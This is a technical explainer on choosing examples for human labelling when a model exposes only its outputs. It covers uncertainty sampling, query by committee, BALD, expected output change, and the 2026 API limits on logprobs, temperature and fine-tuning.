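# Selecting examples for human labelling when only a model's outputs can be seen

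## The labelling problem and the degrees of access to a model

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person should label next. A label is the correct answer for one example, such as the diagnosis for a scan, the topic of a customer's message, or the price at which a house sold. Unlabelled examples are usually plentiful, but labelling takes somebody's time, often an expert's. A developer who can pay for a thousand labels therefore wants to choose the examples whose labels will help the model most. The usual approach is to use a partly trained model to find examples on which its predictions are uncertain, or whose labels would change it a great deal.

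Many of the best-known ways of measuring this use numbers from inside the model, which are often unavailable. A company that calls a language model over the internet may receive only the text of its answers, and then has to choose examples based on that text alone.

### The active learning loop

Suppose a shop has 50,000 unsorted messages from customers and wants a classifier that files each one as a complaint, an order or a question. The messages form the pool, the set of unlabelled examples from which the algorithm chooses. The work then runs in a loop:

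1. The developer draws a small set of messages at random, and people label them.
2. The developer trains a first model on those labels.
3. The model classifies every message left in the pool, and the selector gives each message a selection score, a number that stands for how much its label should help. (The literature calls the formula behind it an acquisition function.)
4. The selector sends the messages with the best scores to people. Each one is a label request.
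5. The developer adds the new labels to the training set and trains the model again.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the money runs out or the model stops improving.

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, ran this loop on neural networks, starting with labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and then requesting more in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. After each batch, they trained a new network from scratch until it classified more than 99% of its training examples correctly. Developers request labels in batches to avoid retraining a large network after every label. But the hundred messages with the best scores may be near-copies of one complaint, so that a single label would have been enough for all of them.

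The first examples are chosen at random because an untrained model can't produce useful scores. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, describes a way around this in which a language model writes the first labels. The survey also broadens the stopping rule so that the budget can include the cost of prompting a language model as well as human work.

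Methods differ mainly in step 3. Suppose a classifier gives one message the probabilities 0.50 for complaint, 0.30 for order and 0.20 for question, and gives another message 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Confidence sampling selects the messages whose largest probability is lowest, so these two tie. Margin sampling selects the messages with the smallest gap between the two largest probabilities, so it ranks the second message, with a gap of 0.01, ahead of the first, with a gap of 0.20. Entropy sampling uses the spread of the whole distribution. These rules take little computation, but all of them need the probabilities.

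### Counting the labels saved

To find out whether a selection rule is worth the trouble, researchers run the loop twice, once with the rule and once with the random baseline, which labels the same number of examples drawn uniformly from the pool. Plotting test accuracy against the number of labels gives a learning curve for each run. The label saving is the horizontal distance between the curves. If $N_{\text{random}}(a)$ and $N_{\text{rule}}(a)$ are the numbers of labels at which each curve first reaches accuracy $a$, then

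$$\text{label saving}(a) = N_{\text{random}}(a) - N_{\text{rule}}(a).$$

In an invented example, the random baseline reaches 90% accuracy at 4,000 labels and the rule reaches it at 2,500, a saving of 1,500 labels, or 37.5%. Papers often report the difference in accuracy at a given number of labels instead, which can give a very different impression. If the random baseline is at 88.5% with 2,500 labels, the same result would be reported as a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Late in training, when the accuracy curves are nearly flat, a tiny difference in accuracy can correspond to thousands of labels, even if it comes from noise between runs. Ash and colleagues repeated every experiment five times for that sort of reason.

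The number of labels a selection rule saves depends on the target accuracy, because the curves of accuracy against number of labels can cross. In several of the experiments by Ash and colleagues, rules that chose varied examples from the pool did better in the early rounds, but rules that chose the examples the model was least certain about overtook them later. The saving can also be negative. Core-set selection, which picks examples that lie far apart in the network's internal representation, often did worse than random choice on complex data when the network lacked the convolutional structure that suits images.

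Tuning a selection rule adds a further cost that learning curves tend to leave out. A developer who tries several settings pays for new labels each time, since each setting picks different examples. In an experiment on a public dataset, this costs nothing because the labels already exist, but in real use it could easily cancel the saving.

### Three levels of access

A selector's access to the model determines what it can compute in step 3. With *internal access*, it can use the model's weights, gradients (how the error would change if each weight moved a little) or embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the network). With *score access*, it can use the probabilities the model assigns to labels or to tokens (the words and pieces of words from which a language model builds its text). With *outputs-only access*, it can use only the model's answers.

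| Access | Familiar methods that remain | Familiar methods that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | All, if the model has gradients | None |
| Score | Confidence, margin and entropy sampling; BALD, which scores the disagreement within a committee of models | BADGE, BAIT, core-set selection on the model's own embeddings |
| Outputs-only | Vote counts in a committee; variation between repeated answers; distances between the inputs themselves | Those above, and also confidence, margin and entropy sampling and BALD in its usual form for classifiers |

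BADGE, the method that Ash and colleagues introduced, is a good example of what disappears. Its starting point is that a label matters if it would produce a large gradient, and so a large change in the model. The true label is unknown before a person supplies it, so BADGE pretends that the model's own top prediction is correct and computes the gradient for the last layer of the network on that assumption. For an example $x$ with predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and an embedding $z$ from the layer before the last, the squared length of the gradient under a label $y$ is

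$$\|z\|^2 \cdot \Big[(1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2\Big].$$

The expression is smallest when $y$ is the most probable label. The pretended gradient is therefore a lower bound: whatever the person answers, the real gradient will be at least that long. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the bracket comes to 0.0006, and for 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 it comes to 0.545. With embeddings of equal length, the uncertain example has a gradient about 30 times as long. (The bound can be very loose. If the correct label for the confident example turns out to be one of those with probability 0.01, the bracket jumps to about 1.94, and nothing in the score gave warning of it.)

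BADGE then builds its batch one example at a time, drawing each with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Confident examples all have gradients close to zero, and therefore close to each other, so the batch rarely includes more than a few of them. Near-copies also have similar gradients, so drawing one makes the others unlikely to be drawn. Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with six other rules in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, and it generally matched or beat the best of the other rules.

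The formula uses the probabilities and the embedding $z$. With score access, the selector still has the probabilities and can compute the bracketed term, so it keeps the part of BADGE that measures uncertainty. It loses $z$ and therefore the direction of the gradient, which BADGE uses to avoid selecting near-copies together. With outputs-only access, it has neither the probabilities nor $z$. Kirsch (2023), in *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression*, rebuilt a version of BADGE from predictions alone, but it requires training several models instead of one.

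Kirsch's paper also shows that "black-box" can refer to different levels of access. He calls BALD a black-box technique because it uses only predictions. A regression model's prediction is a single number, so outputs-only access is enough. In the BALD literature, however, a classifier's "predictions" are probabilities over the classes, which a selector can read only with score access. It is therefore worth checking which level of access a "black-box" method assumes before using it with a classifier that returns only labels. Even full access to a model does not always provide gradients. A random forest, which is made of many decision trees, has none.

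### What language-model interfaces offered in late 2026

How much access users get to a language model is largely a commercial decision by its developer, and access has been narrowing. Three features matter for choosing examples. Log probabilities, or "logprobs", are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, and seeing them amounts to score access. The sampling temperature controls how random the answers are. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most likely token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Fine-tuning lets customers train the model further on their own labels.

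OpenAI's developer *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as supporting neither log probabilities nor custom temperature values. The 17 November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2, mentions neither feature. These restrictions began before GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tested the GPT-5 series got the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 did return some log probabilities. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that temperatures other than 1 were rejected. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for such settings differs between models, so a selection script that works today may fail on the next release.

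Anthropic has moved the same way on temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that a request that sets a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the setting. Anthropic also runs a compatibility layer that lets code written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for log probabilities as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says the layer silently ignores most unsupported fields. A script for selecting examples can therefore request probabilities, get no error and continue without them.

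Google's support for log probabilities is less clear. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that a request for log probabilities from Gemini failed, and the reply confirmed that Google's OpenAI-compatible layer did not yet support them. This does not establish what Gemini's native interface returns.

OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to its deprecations page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Nobody will be able to start a new self-serve job from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Amazon Web Services still offers fine-tuning on its Bedrock platform,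 and its published list of supported models includes Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024.

So a selection method for the newest closed models should be designed to need only their outputs. It can still send the same input many times and compare the answers, which can vary because the temperature is fixed at 1, but it can't control how much they vary. Repetition also costs money. According to an older edition of Anthropic's guide, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, each request can return only one answer, so twenty answers take twenty model calls. At the September 2026 prices in OpenAI's changelog, twenty calls with 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens cost about $0.002 on GPT-6 Luna and $0.04 on GPT-6.1 Sol, excluding any reasoning tokens. Scoring a pool of 10,000 examples would therefore cost about $20 on Luna or $400 on Sol. That is cheap compared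 with paying doctors to label the examples, but it may not be worth it if a crowd worker can label each one in five seconds.

### Three situations that share the name "black-box"

Describing a labelling problem requires specifying both the access to the model and what happens to a label after a person supplies it. Papers use "black-box" for situations that have little in common in how the labels are used.

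Kirsch considers a model that people can retrain but not inspect, such as a random forest or a language model that a customer fine-tunes through a developer's service. Each new label joins the training set and changes the model, and its value is the drop in error on unlabelled examples. This is the loop described above, and label saving applies directly. Kirsch motivates the work with language models such as GPT-3 that customers reach through a third party's interface, but his procedure trains a new model after every batch, which a customer without fine-tuning rights cannot do.

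Other work keeps the language model frozen. Labels can still improve its answers if they are included in the prompt as worked examples. Active-Prompt, a 2023 method by Diao and colleagues that Xia and colleagues cover in their survey, has the model answer each question several times, treats variation among the answers as a sign of uncertainty, and has people annotate the questions whose answers vary most. Every later prompt then begins with these annotated questions. Such prompts have traditionally held only a handful of examples, so the whole task may need only a few dozen labels, and halving that number saves little work. Context windows of a million tokens, such as that of Claude Fable 5.2, leave room for far more. Alternatively, the labels can be used to train a second, smaller model, while the frozen one only helps to choose which examples to label. Each label then has to teach the smaller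 model something it lacks, and the frozen model's uncertainty is at best a rough guide to what that is.

The remaining situation involves no learning. A system is in use, nobody is trying to improve it, and people check a sample of its outputs. OpenAI's changelog describes a similar automated check for GPT-6 Astra, in which a monitor looks for possible problems during the model's work as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. When people do the checking, a label is a verdict on one output. Labels can be used to catch individual mistakes before they do harm or to estimate how often the system fails, and these two purposes call for different samples. Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who checks the 200 most suspicious might find 60 errors, but the 30% failure rate in that sample is almost useless for estimating the overall rate. A reviewer who checks 200 at random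 will find about four, which gives a fair but imprecise estimate.

Verdicts of this kind also go out of date faster than training labels. The correct topic for a customer's message stays correct if the shop changes models, but a count of errors applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Some versions are short-lived. OpenAI replaced the model behind its "chat-latest" name in August, October and November 2026, so by the middle of October a failure rate measured in September no longer described the model that customers reached under that name.

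## Ambiguity, ignorance and disagreement between models

A model can be uncertain about a message because the message is ambiguous, so that careful people would disagree on its label, or because the model was trained on too few messages like it. Ambiguity is called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance from too little training data is called epistemic uncertainty. Extra labels can usually remove ignorance but not ambiguity, so a selection method that doesn't distinguish them may use the whole labelling budget on examples that don't improve the model.

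*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first published in 1999) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A classifier trained on enough flips will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time. It is very uncertain about every flip, yet training it on more flips won't make it more accurate.

Suppose three models form a committee, and each gives a probability that a message is harmful. For four messages, the probabilities are:

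- A: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
- B: 0.9, 0.5, 0.1
- C: 0.95, 0.95, 0.05
- D: 0.98, 0.98, 0.98

Message A looks ambiguous, since all three models give both labels similar probabilities. On C, each model is confident, but one predicts a different label from the other two, so a human label would be strong evidence against one side. B shows some ambiguity and some disagreement, and D looks settled.

### Scores from a single set of probabilities

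Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the name "uncertainty sampling" to the practice of labelling the examples about which the current classifier is least certain. They had two classes and chose the examples with probabilities closest to 0.5. With more classes, the idea extends to the confidence, margin and entropy rules described earlier. If $p_1$ is the largest probability and $p_2$ the second largest, their scores are

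$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_1, \qquad \text{margin} = p_1 - p_2, \qquad \text{predictive entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

With two classes, all three measures rank examples the same way because each depends only on the distance from 0.5, but with three classes they can disagree. Of the two customer messages compared earlier, margin sampling selects the one with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Entropy sampling selects the one with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which has the higher entropy (1.49 bits against 1.07) because its third class is still a real possibility.

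To apply these scores to the committee, the selector first averages the members' probabilities. The averages for A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.98, and the predictive entropies are 1.00, 1.00, 0.93 and 0.14 bits. A and B tie for first place because averaging hides the difference between them. A single model that gave both messages 0.5 would not show that difference either.

Uncertainty sampling can still save many labels. Lewis and Gale tested it on 319,463 news headlines, using ten topics that each covered fewer than 1 headline in 200. They started with three headlines on the topic and requested four more labels at a time, up to a total of 999. In most cases this matched or beat random samples of 100,000 or more. But some of that gap came from their classifier, which evidently made poor use of large training sets. For six of the ten topics, it did better with 999 chosen labels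 than with all 319,463. Rare topics also make random sampling look especially bad, because 500 random headlines may easily contain none on the topic.

A selector that sees only outputs must estimate the probabilities used in these scores, either from the share of committee members that give each answer or from repeated answers by one language model.

### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposes a way to choose examples using only the models' answers. Several models are trained on the same labelled data, each drawn at random from all the models that fit those labels perfectly. The selector looks for an input that half of this committee classifies as positive and half as negative. Either label then rules out about half of the models that were still possible. With a large committee, the information gained per label approaches one bit, the most that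 a yes-or-no answer can provide.

A simple illustration is a guessing game in which a hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each label shows whether a chosen point is above or below it. Ten labels at random points narrow the number down to an interval with an average length of 1/6, while ten labels that each halve the interval narrow it down to a length of 1/1024. In a complicated model, nobody can calculate which example would halve the remaining possibilities, but an even split in a committee of models is a good sign that an example would do so.

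Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that two committee members can be enough. The error falls exponentially with the number of labels as long as each label brings at least some fixed amount of information. But Lewis and Gale point out that the theory requires error-free labels, a classifier that gets everything right, and a way to draw at random from all the classifiers that fit the data. Message A doesn't meet the first two requirements, because people will label messages like it inconsistently and no classifier can match all their labels.

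The search also gets slower as the models improve. Seung and colleagues note that the time needed to find a disagreement is inversely proportional to the error. If two members disagree on 1% of messages, the selector must check about 100 messages, and make 200 model calls, for each one it sends to a person.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan adapted the method to noisy labels and to committees of any size. If $V(c)$ of the $k$ members choose class $c$, and there are $|C|$ classes, their normalised *vote entropy* is

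$$D = -\frac{1}{\log \min(k, |C|)} \sum_c \frac{V(c)}{k} \log \frac{V(c)}{k}.$$

Vote entropy is 0 when all members of a committee choose the same class, and never more than 1. In one example, a committee of four predicts flips of coloured coins. The members put the probability of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 for red coins, and at 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for blue coins. Single flips of the two colours are about equally unpredictable, with average entropies of 0.98 and 0.99 bits. But all four members predict heads for red, which gives a vote entropy of 0, while they split evenly on blue, which gives a vote entropy of 1. Seeing more red flips would probably not change the committee's prediction, whereas seeing more blue flips could.

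In tests on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, every version of the method needed substantially fewer labels than training on all the text in order. The simplest version, which uses two models and requests a label whenever they disagree, did very well.

### BALD and the entropy that the members share

Votes leave out how confident each member is. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, include it through a score they call BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. BALD is the amount that a label is expected to reveal about which model is right. (Information theory calls this the mutual information between the label and the model.) If $\theta$ stands for the unknown right model and $y$ for the label, it has two equivalent forms:

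$$I(y;\theta) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first form is the natural definition, but it is hard to use. It requires the selector to imagine each possible label for each example, update its beliefs about the whole model every time, and measure how much uncertainty is left. A neural network can have billions of parameters, so this is usually hopeless. The second form contains only predictions. For a committee of $M$ members it becomes

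$$\text{disagreement} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

The two forms agree on message C. Before the label arrives, each of the three members is equally likely to be the right one, which is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. The committee's average probability that a person will label C harmful is 0.65. That label would leave the first two members about equally plausible and nearly rule out the third, so 1.15 bits would remain. The opposite label, with probability 0.35, would strongly favour the third member, and 0.55 bits would remain. On average 0.94 bits remain, so the label provides about 0.65 bits of information. The second form gives the same number by subtracting 0.286 from 0.934, without working out what either label would imply.

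| Message | Entropy of the average prediction (bits) | Average entropy of the members (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| C | 0.934 | 0.286 | 0.648 |
| D | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |

C now comes first, and A drops from joint first to joint last. Walmsley and colleagues (2019), who used BALD to choose galaxies for labelling in *Galaxy Zoo*, explain that a high score comes from confident disagreement. B scores lower than C because the second member makes no firm prediction about it that a label could contradict. Neither entropy nor disagreement would select D ahead of the others, even if all three members are wrong about it in the same way.

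The disagreement score is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the committee's mean. McCallum and Nigam proposed that measure in 1998. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan mention it in a footnote and say it isn't clear whether it has any advantage over vote entropy. It clearly does on the four messages, but only because the members give probabilities.

In regression, disagreement depends on the spread of the predictions. Suppose three members predict prices of £290,000, £300,000 and £310,000 for one house, and £200,000, £300,000 and £400,000 for another. If $v$ is the variance of the predictions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in sale prices, a Gaussian approximation gives a disagreement of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + v/\sigma^2)$. When the noise is the same for every house, as Kirsch assumes, the ranking depends only on $v$, and the second house ranks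 far above the first. If unusual houses have much noisier prices, ranking by $v$ alone will overrate them.

BALD scores each example separately, although Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, extend it to joint scores for whole batches.

### How well disagreement tracks ignorance

BALD's advantage over entropy depends on how much of the pool is ambiguous. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a cluster of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy sampling did badly on it because it kept selecting those points, whose labels were noise. But on many of their real datasets entropy did as well as BALD, and they infer that those datasets were mostly free of noise. Across all their classification experiments, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to get within 2.5% of the performance of a model trained on the entire pool. A developer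 who sorts messages by language could therefore probably use entropy. The case for BALD is much stronger when sorting messages by harmfulness, because people often disagree about what is harmful.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that BALD only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, so it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of ignorance and the remaining uncertainty as ambiguity. The estimate relies on the model's own predictions of what those data will look like, which can be poor when the model has been trained on little data. In the active learning experiments the paper examines, plain predictive entropy was often the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, but BALD still selected better examples to label.

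Their explanation is that active learning rewards short-term gains. The selector picks an example, retrains and picks again, so what the model can learn from the next label matters more than what it could learn from an infinite supply of labels. In simple models where they could calculate everything exactly, BALD tracked the next label's information about the parameters much better than it tracked the long-run change in predictions. They don't claim that this holds in general. Information about the parameters is also only a stand-in for better predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle. For example, a committee might disagree most about messages in a language that none of the shop's customers use.

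A more serious problem is that a committee can agree when all its members are ignorant. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions of inputs. All the training data come from one region, where labels are fair coin flips. A hidden switch determines the labels in the other region, and the training data give no information about its setting. In a good committee, some members would predict the labels for one setting and some the labels for the other. In a version with 10% noise, the correct disagreement is 0.53 bits. When Young trained committees of eight small networks on this problem, their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

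The networks agreed because they had trained well. If the switch is equally likely to be on or off, a prediction of 0.5 has the lowest expected loss, and every member converged on it. Some members' predictions should have been near 0.9 and others near 0.1, but together they looked like the predictions for message A. A row of 0.5s can therefore mean either that a message is ambiguous or that all the members have learned the same hedged prediction.

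This collapse applies to models trained across many related problems, which Young says include in-context learners (models that pick up a task from examples in their input). For models that fit one fixed dataset perfectly, Young finds that disagreement is distorted in a different way, because it depends on how widely the developer scattered the starting weights. That seems less harmful to selection, since in Young's linear example wider scattering multiplies the variance of every prediction by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of the pool unchanged. Picking the top 100 examples would still work, but a rule such as "label everything above 0.3 bits" would not. These results come from deliberately simple constructions in a single-author preprint, and they don't show how often real committees collapse.

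Young's example also shows that some ignorance remains however many labels are collected from the wrong region. If the pool contains nothing from the second region, the developer needs a different pool. If one pool example in 1,000 comes from that region, the random baseline will need about 1,000 labels to find the first one. A selector could pick it out directly, but only if its committee hasn't collapsed.

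### Building a committee without seeing inside the models

The BALD formula treats the committee members as draws from a Bayesian posterior, meaning that each model appears in proportion to how plausible the labelled data make it. Researchers often use committees that don't meet this condition. The formula still returns a number for any set of predictions, so the meaning of that number depends on why the members differ.

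Retraining on resampled data comes closest to the theory. From 1,000 labelled messages, the developer draws 1,000 with replacement and trains a model on them, then repeats this for each member of the committee. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the original messages. If only one labelled message contains a certain kind of threat, more than a third of the members will be trained without it, and they will probably differ from the rest on similar messages. This variation shows which predictions depend on only a few labels, and new labels can fix that kind of ignorance. Kirsch builds committees this way for models such as random forests. The method's weakness is that all members share a model design and any systematic mistakes in the labels. It also requires retraining every member after each batch. For a closed language model, the developer must pay for several fine-tuning jobs each time, if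 the provider still offers fine-tuning.

An alternative that needs fewer resources is to leave the model unchanged and train each member on the same data from different starting weights. But this captures only random variation in training, to which Young's objections apply most directly.

With a frozen language model, the prompt can supply the variation between committee members. Bickford Smith and colleagues count in-context learning among the ways a model updates on data, so giving each member a different random set of labelled demonstrations is roughly equivalent to resampling. If the answer changes with the demonstrations, the model has a weak grasp of the task, and another label might help. But answers can also change with the order of the demonstrations or with trivial changes in wording, and labelling the message does not fix that. A developer can check for order effects by shuffling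 the same demonstrations several times. If shuffling produces as much disagreement as swapping in new demonstrations, the committee's disagreement is mostly noise.

Rewriting the instructions can instead reveal gaps in the definition of a label. One prompt might define harmful messages as threats, while another includes insults. If their answers to an insulting message differ, the developer should decide whether insults count before paying for more labels. All the prompts use the same model weights, so whatever the model learned wrongly in its original training will usually appear in every answer.

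Models from different vendors vary more widely in their training data, design and policies on what counts as harmful, so they are more likely to expose a mistake that one model makes under every prompt. But their disagreements reflect differences between products, and the disputed examples may not be ones that the developer's own model has yet to learn. One weak model can also create a lot of misleading disagreement. Suppose two good models agree on a message and the third answers at random. Half the time the vote will be 2–1, and the message will look exactly like C. If the third model instead expressed its uncertainty as a probability of 0.5, and the other two gave 0.98, the disagreement would be only 0.25 bits.

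For committees made from different prompts or vendors, the case above rests mainly on reasoning about where the variation comes from, so it would be sensible to test such a committee against the random baseline on a few hundred already labelled examples.

### When the members return only labels

If each member returns only "harmful" or "not harmful", the selector has to treat every answer as certain, so each member's own entropy is zero. BALD then subtracts zero, and its score reduces to vote entropy.

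With three members and two classes, a message can score only 0, for a unanimous vote, or 0.92, for a 2–1 split. Message D scores 0 and C scores 0.92, as does B, whichever way its undecided member votes. The score for A depends on how the members break ties. If each picks at random, they will split 2–1 three times out of four, so A will usually tie with C and the scores will not show the distinction that BALD was meant to provide.

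A larger committee gives a finer scale but doesn't fix this. Suppose one coin has landed heads 5 times in 10, and another 500 times in 1,000. Members drawn to fit these records will have estimates scattered around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the first coin and 0.016 for the second. BALD is about 0.08 bits for the first coin and 0.0007 for the second, because there is little left to learn about the second. But about half the members are above 0.5 in both cases, so the votes split evenly however much data arrives. Houlsby and colleagues tried voting committees of 2 and 100 members, and found that voting did poorly on their noisy dataset for the same reason as entropy.

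Voting does filter out one common kind of ambiguity. If all three members give a message a probability of 0.6, its predictive entropy is 0.97 bits, and entropy sampling would rank it above C. The members would vote unanimously, so selection by vote would correctly skip the message, since another label is unlikely to change the decision. Voting wastes labels mostly on examples near 0.5.

Even there, BALD's ranking isn't always clearly better. The blue coins have the maximum vote entropy but a disagreement of only 0.007 bits. Their vote entropy is high because the decision is still open, and getting it right would raise accuracy on blue coins from 45% to 55%. Their BALD score is near zero because one flip gives almost no information about whether the true probability is 0.45 or 0.55. It would take about 270 flips to tell these apart with 95% reliability. Whether that many flips are worthwhile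 depends on how many blue coins the classifier will be used on.

If the members' answers vary from call to call, asking each member the same question several times can recover some of the lost information about confidence. Five answers from a member at 0.5 will all match about 6% of the time, compared with about 77% for a member at 0.95. Fifteen model calls per message would therefore usually be enough to tell A from C, as long as the variation in a model's answers reflects its probabilities.

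## Influence on other predictions and the choice of batches

A committee of models can disagree strongly about an example whose label would reveal nothing about the rest of the pool. Suppose ten models of house prices differ by hundreds of thousands of pounds over a converted lighthouse. Its sale price would correct their predictions for the lighthouse but leave those for 10,000 terraced houses about as wrong as before. The models may differ by only £20,000 over one of the terraced houses, but if they differ in the same way over every house on its street, that one sale price could correct their predictions for the whole street.

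*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* gives an extreme case. A model has to learn a curve, but only the stretch from 0 to 1 matters, and the labels come from the points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the information these labels give about the whole curve grows without limit, and so does their BALD score, while the information they give about the stretch from 0 to 1 shrinks to zero. Large pools cause a milder version of this problem because they contain more unusual points. In a simulation with 100,000 unlabelled points, BALD kept choosing points at the extremes and did much worse than random selection.

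A selector with access only to a model's outputs can estimate influence by retraining the model on made-up labels and measuring how far the other predictions move, or by checking which predictions rise and fall together across a committee of models.

### Retraining on made-up labels

Rubens, Sheinman and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning in Black-Box Settings*, used retraining to measure a label's influence on other predictions. Their method was meant for systems such as the most accurate entry in the Netflix film-recommendation contest, which combined more than 100 models built by people in different parts of the world. It would be difficult to derive a selection rule from the internals of such a system, but anyone running it can add a label, retrain it and compare the predictions.

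Let $\hat{y}_t$ be the list of predictions after $t$ labels, $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ the list after one more, and $y$ the true values. If $G$ is the total squared error, the reduction from the extra label splits into two terms:

$$G_t - G_{t+1} = \underbrace{\|\hat{y}_{t+1} - \hat{y}_t\|^2}_{\text{squared change}} + \underbrace{2\,\langle \hat{y}_{t+1} - \hat{y}_t,\; y - \hat{y}_{t+1} \rangle}_{\text{cross term}}.$$

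Suppose a house is worth £300,000 and the model predicts £260,000. Working in thousands of pounds, if the new label moves the prediction to 280, the squared change is 400 and the cross term is 800, so the squared error falls by their sum, 1,200. If the prediction moves the wrong way, to 240, the squared change is still 400, but the cross term is −2,400 and the squared error rises by 2,000. If it overshoots to 350, the squared change is 8,100, the cross term is −9,000 and the squared error rises by 900.

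The cross term requires the true values of all the examples, which the selector doesn't have. The squared change requires only a guess at one label, so Rubens and colleagues keep it and drop the cross term. This relies on predictions usually moving towards the truth. In their data, predictions moved part of the way to the truth much more often than they moved away from it or past it, and they rarely became much worse.

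Because the label is unknown, they average over every value it could take. For a user rating films from one to five stars, the algorithm is:

1. Train the model on the user's existing ratings and record its predictions for the other films.
2. Pretend that the user gave a candidate film one star, retrain the model, and add up the squared changes in its predictions.
3. Do the same for two, three, four and five stars, and average the five totals.
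4. Repeat this for every candidate, and ask the user to rate the film with the largest average.

(The printed pseudocode subtracts the squared changes where the formula adds them, which is evidently a slip.)

The average in step 3 is the expected output change, which takes a lot of computation. Choosing one of 50 candidate films takes 250 retrainings. A shop with 10,000 unsorted messages and three possible labels would need 30,000 retrainings, each followed by 10,000 predictions, to choose a single message. House prices can take any value, so the developer would also have to decide which made-up prices to try.

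In linear regression, a formula replaces the retraining, although it requires access to the model's internals. The formula shows why the lighthouse usually scores too low to be selected. The squared change in predictions equals the squared gap between the label and the current prediction, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the inputs. One part of that factor reflects how much the candidate differs from the training data and can never exceed 1. The other part adds up the candidate's effect on every other example, so it can be far larger in a big pool, but it is almost zero for a lighthouse unrelated to the other examples.

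The formula also shows a problem with treating all labels as equally likely. For a film with a predicted rating of 3, the average squared gap over the five possible ratings is 2. For a film predicted at 4.8, it is 5.24, mostly because of one-star and two-star ratings that the user is very unlikely to give. If two films are equally influential, the algorithm therefore picks the one with the more extreme prediction.

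Outliers are also a problem, because one wrongly recorded price can pull a regression line towards it and change thousands of predictions. Rubens and colleagues acknowledge that their score will favour such examples, and recommend removing outliers from the pool or using a learning method that resists them. They also argue that influential examples are worth the risk when there are few labels, since one may reveal a pattern shared by many other examples. That seems right for the first few labels, but the size of the change in predictions doesn't distinguish a new pattern from a recording error.

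They tested the method on MovieLens, a collection of about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users. For each of 100 randomly chosen users, the selector could pick from 50 films, and the rest of that user's ratings served as the test set. The model was a linear regression. They compared the method with random choice and with four classical rules that use knowledge of the model, for training sets of one to ten ratings. They present the results as evidence that their method works and describe the differences as statistically significant at the 95% level. But they show the errors only in a chart, without printed values, so readers can't calculate how many labels the method saves. A test with a linear model and at most ten labels also gives little guidance for a neural network trained on thousands of labels.

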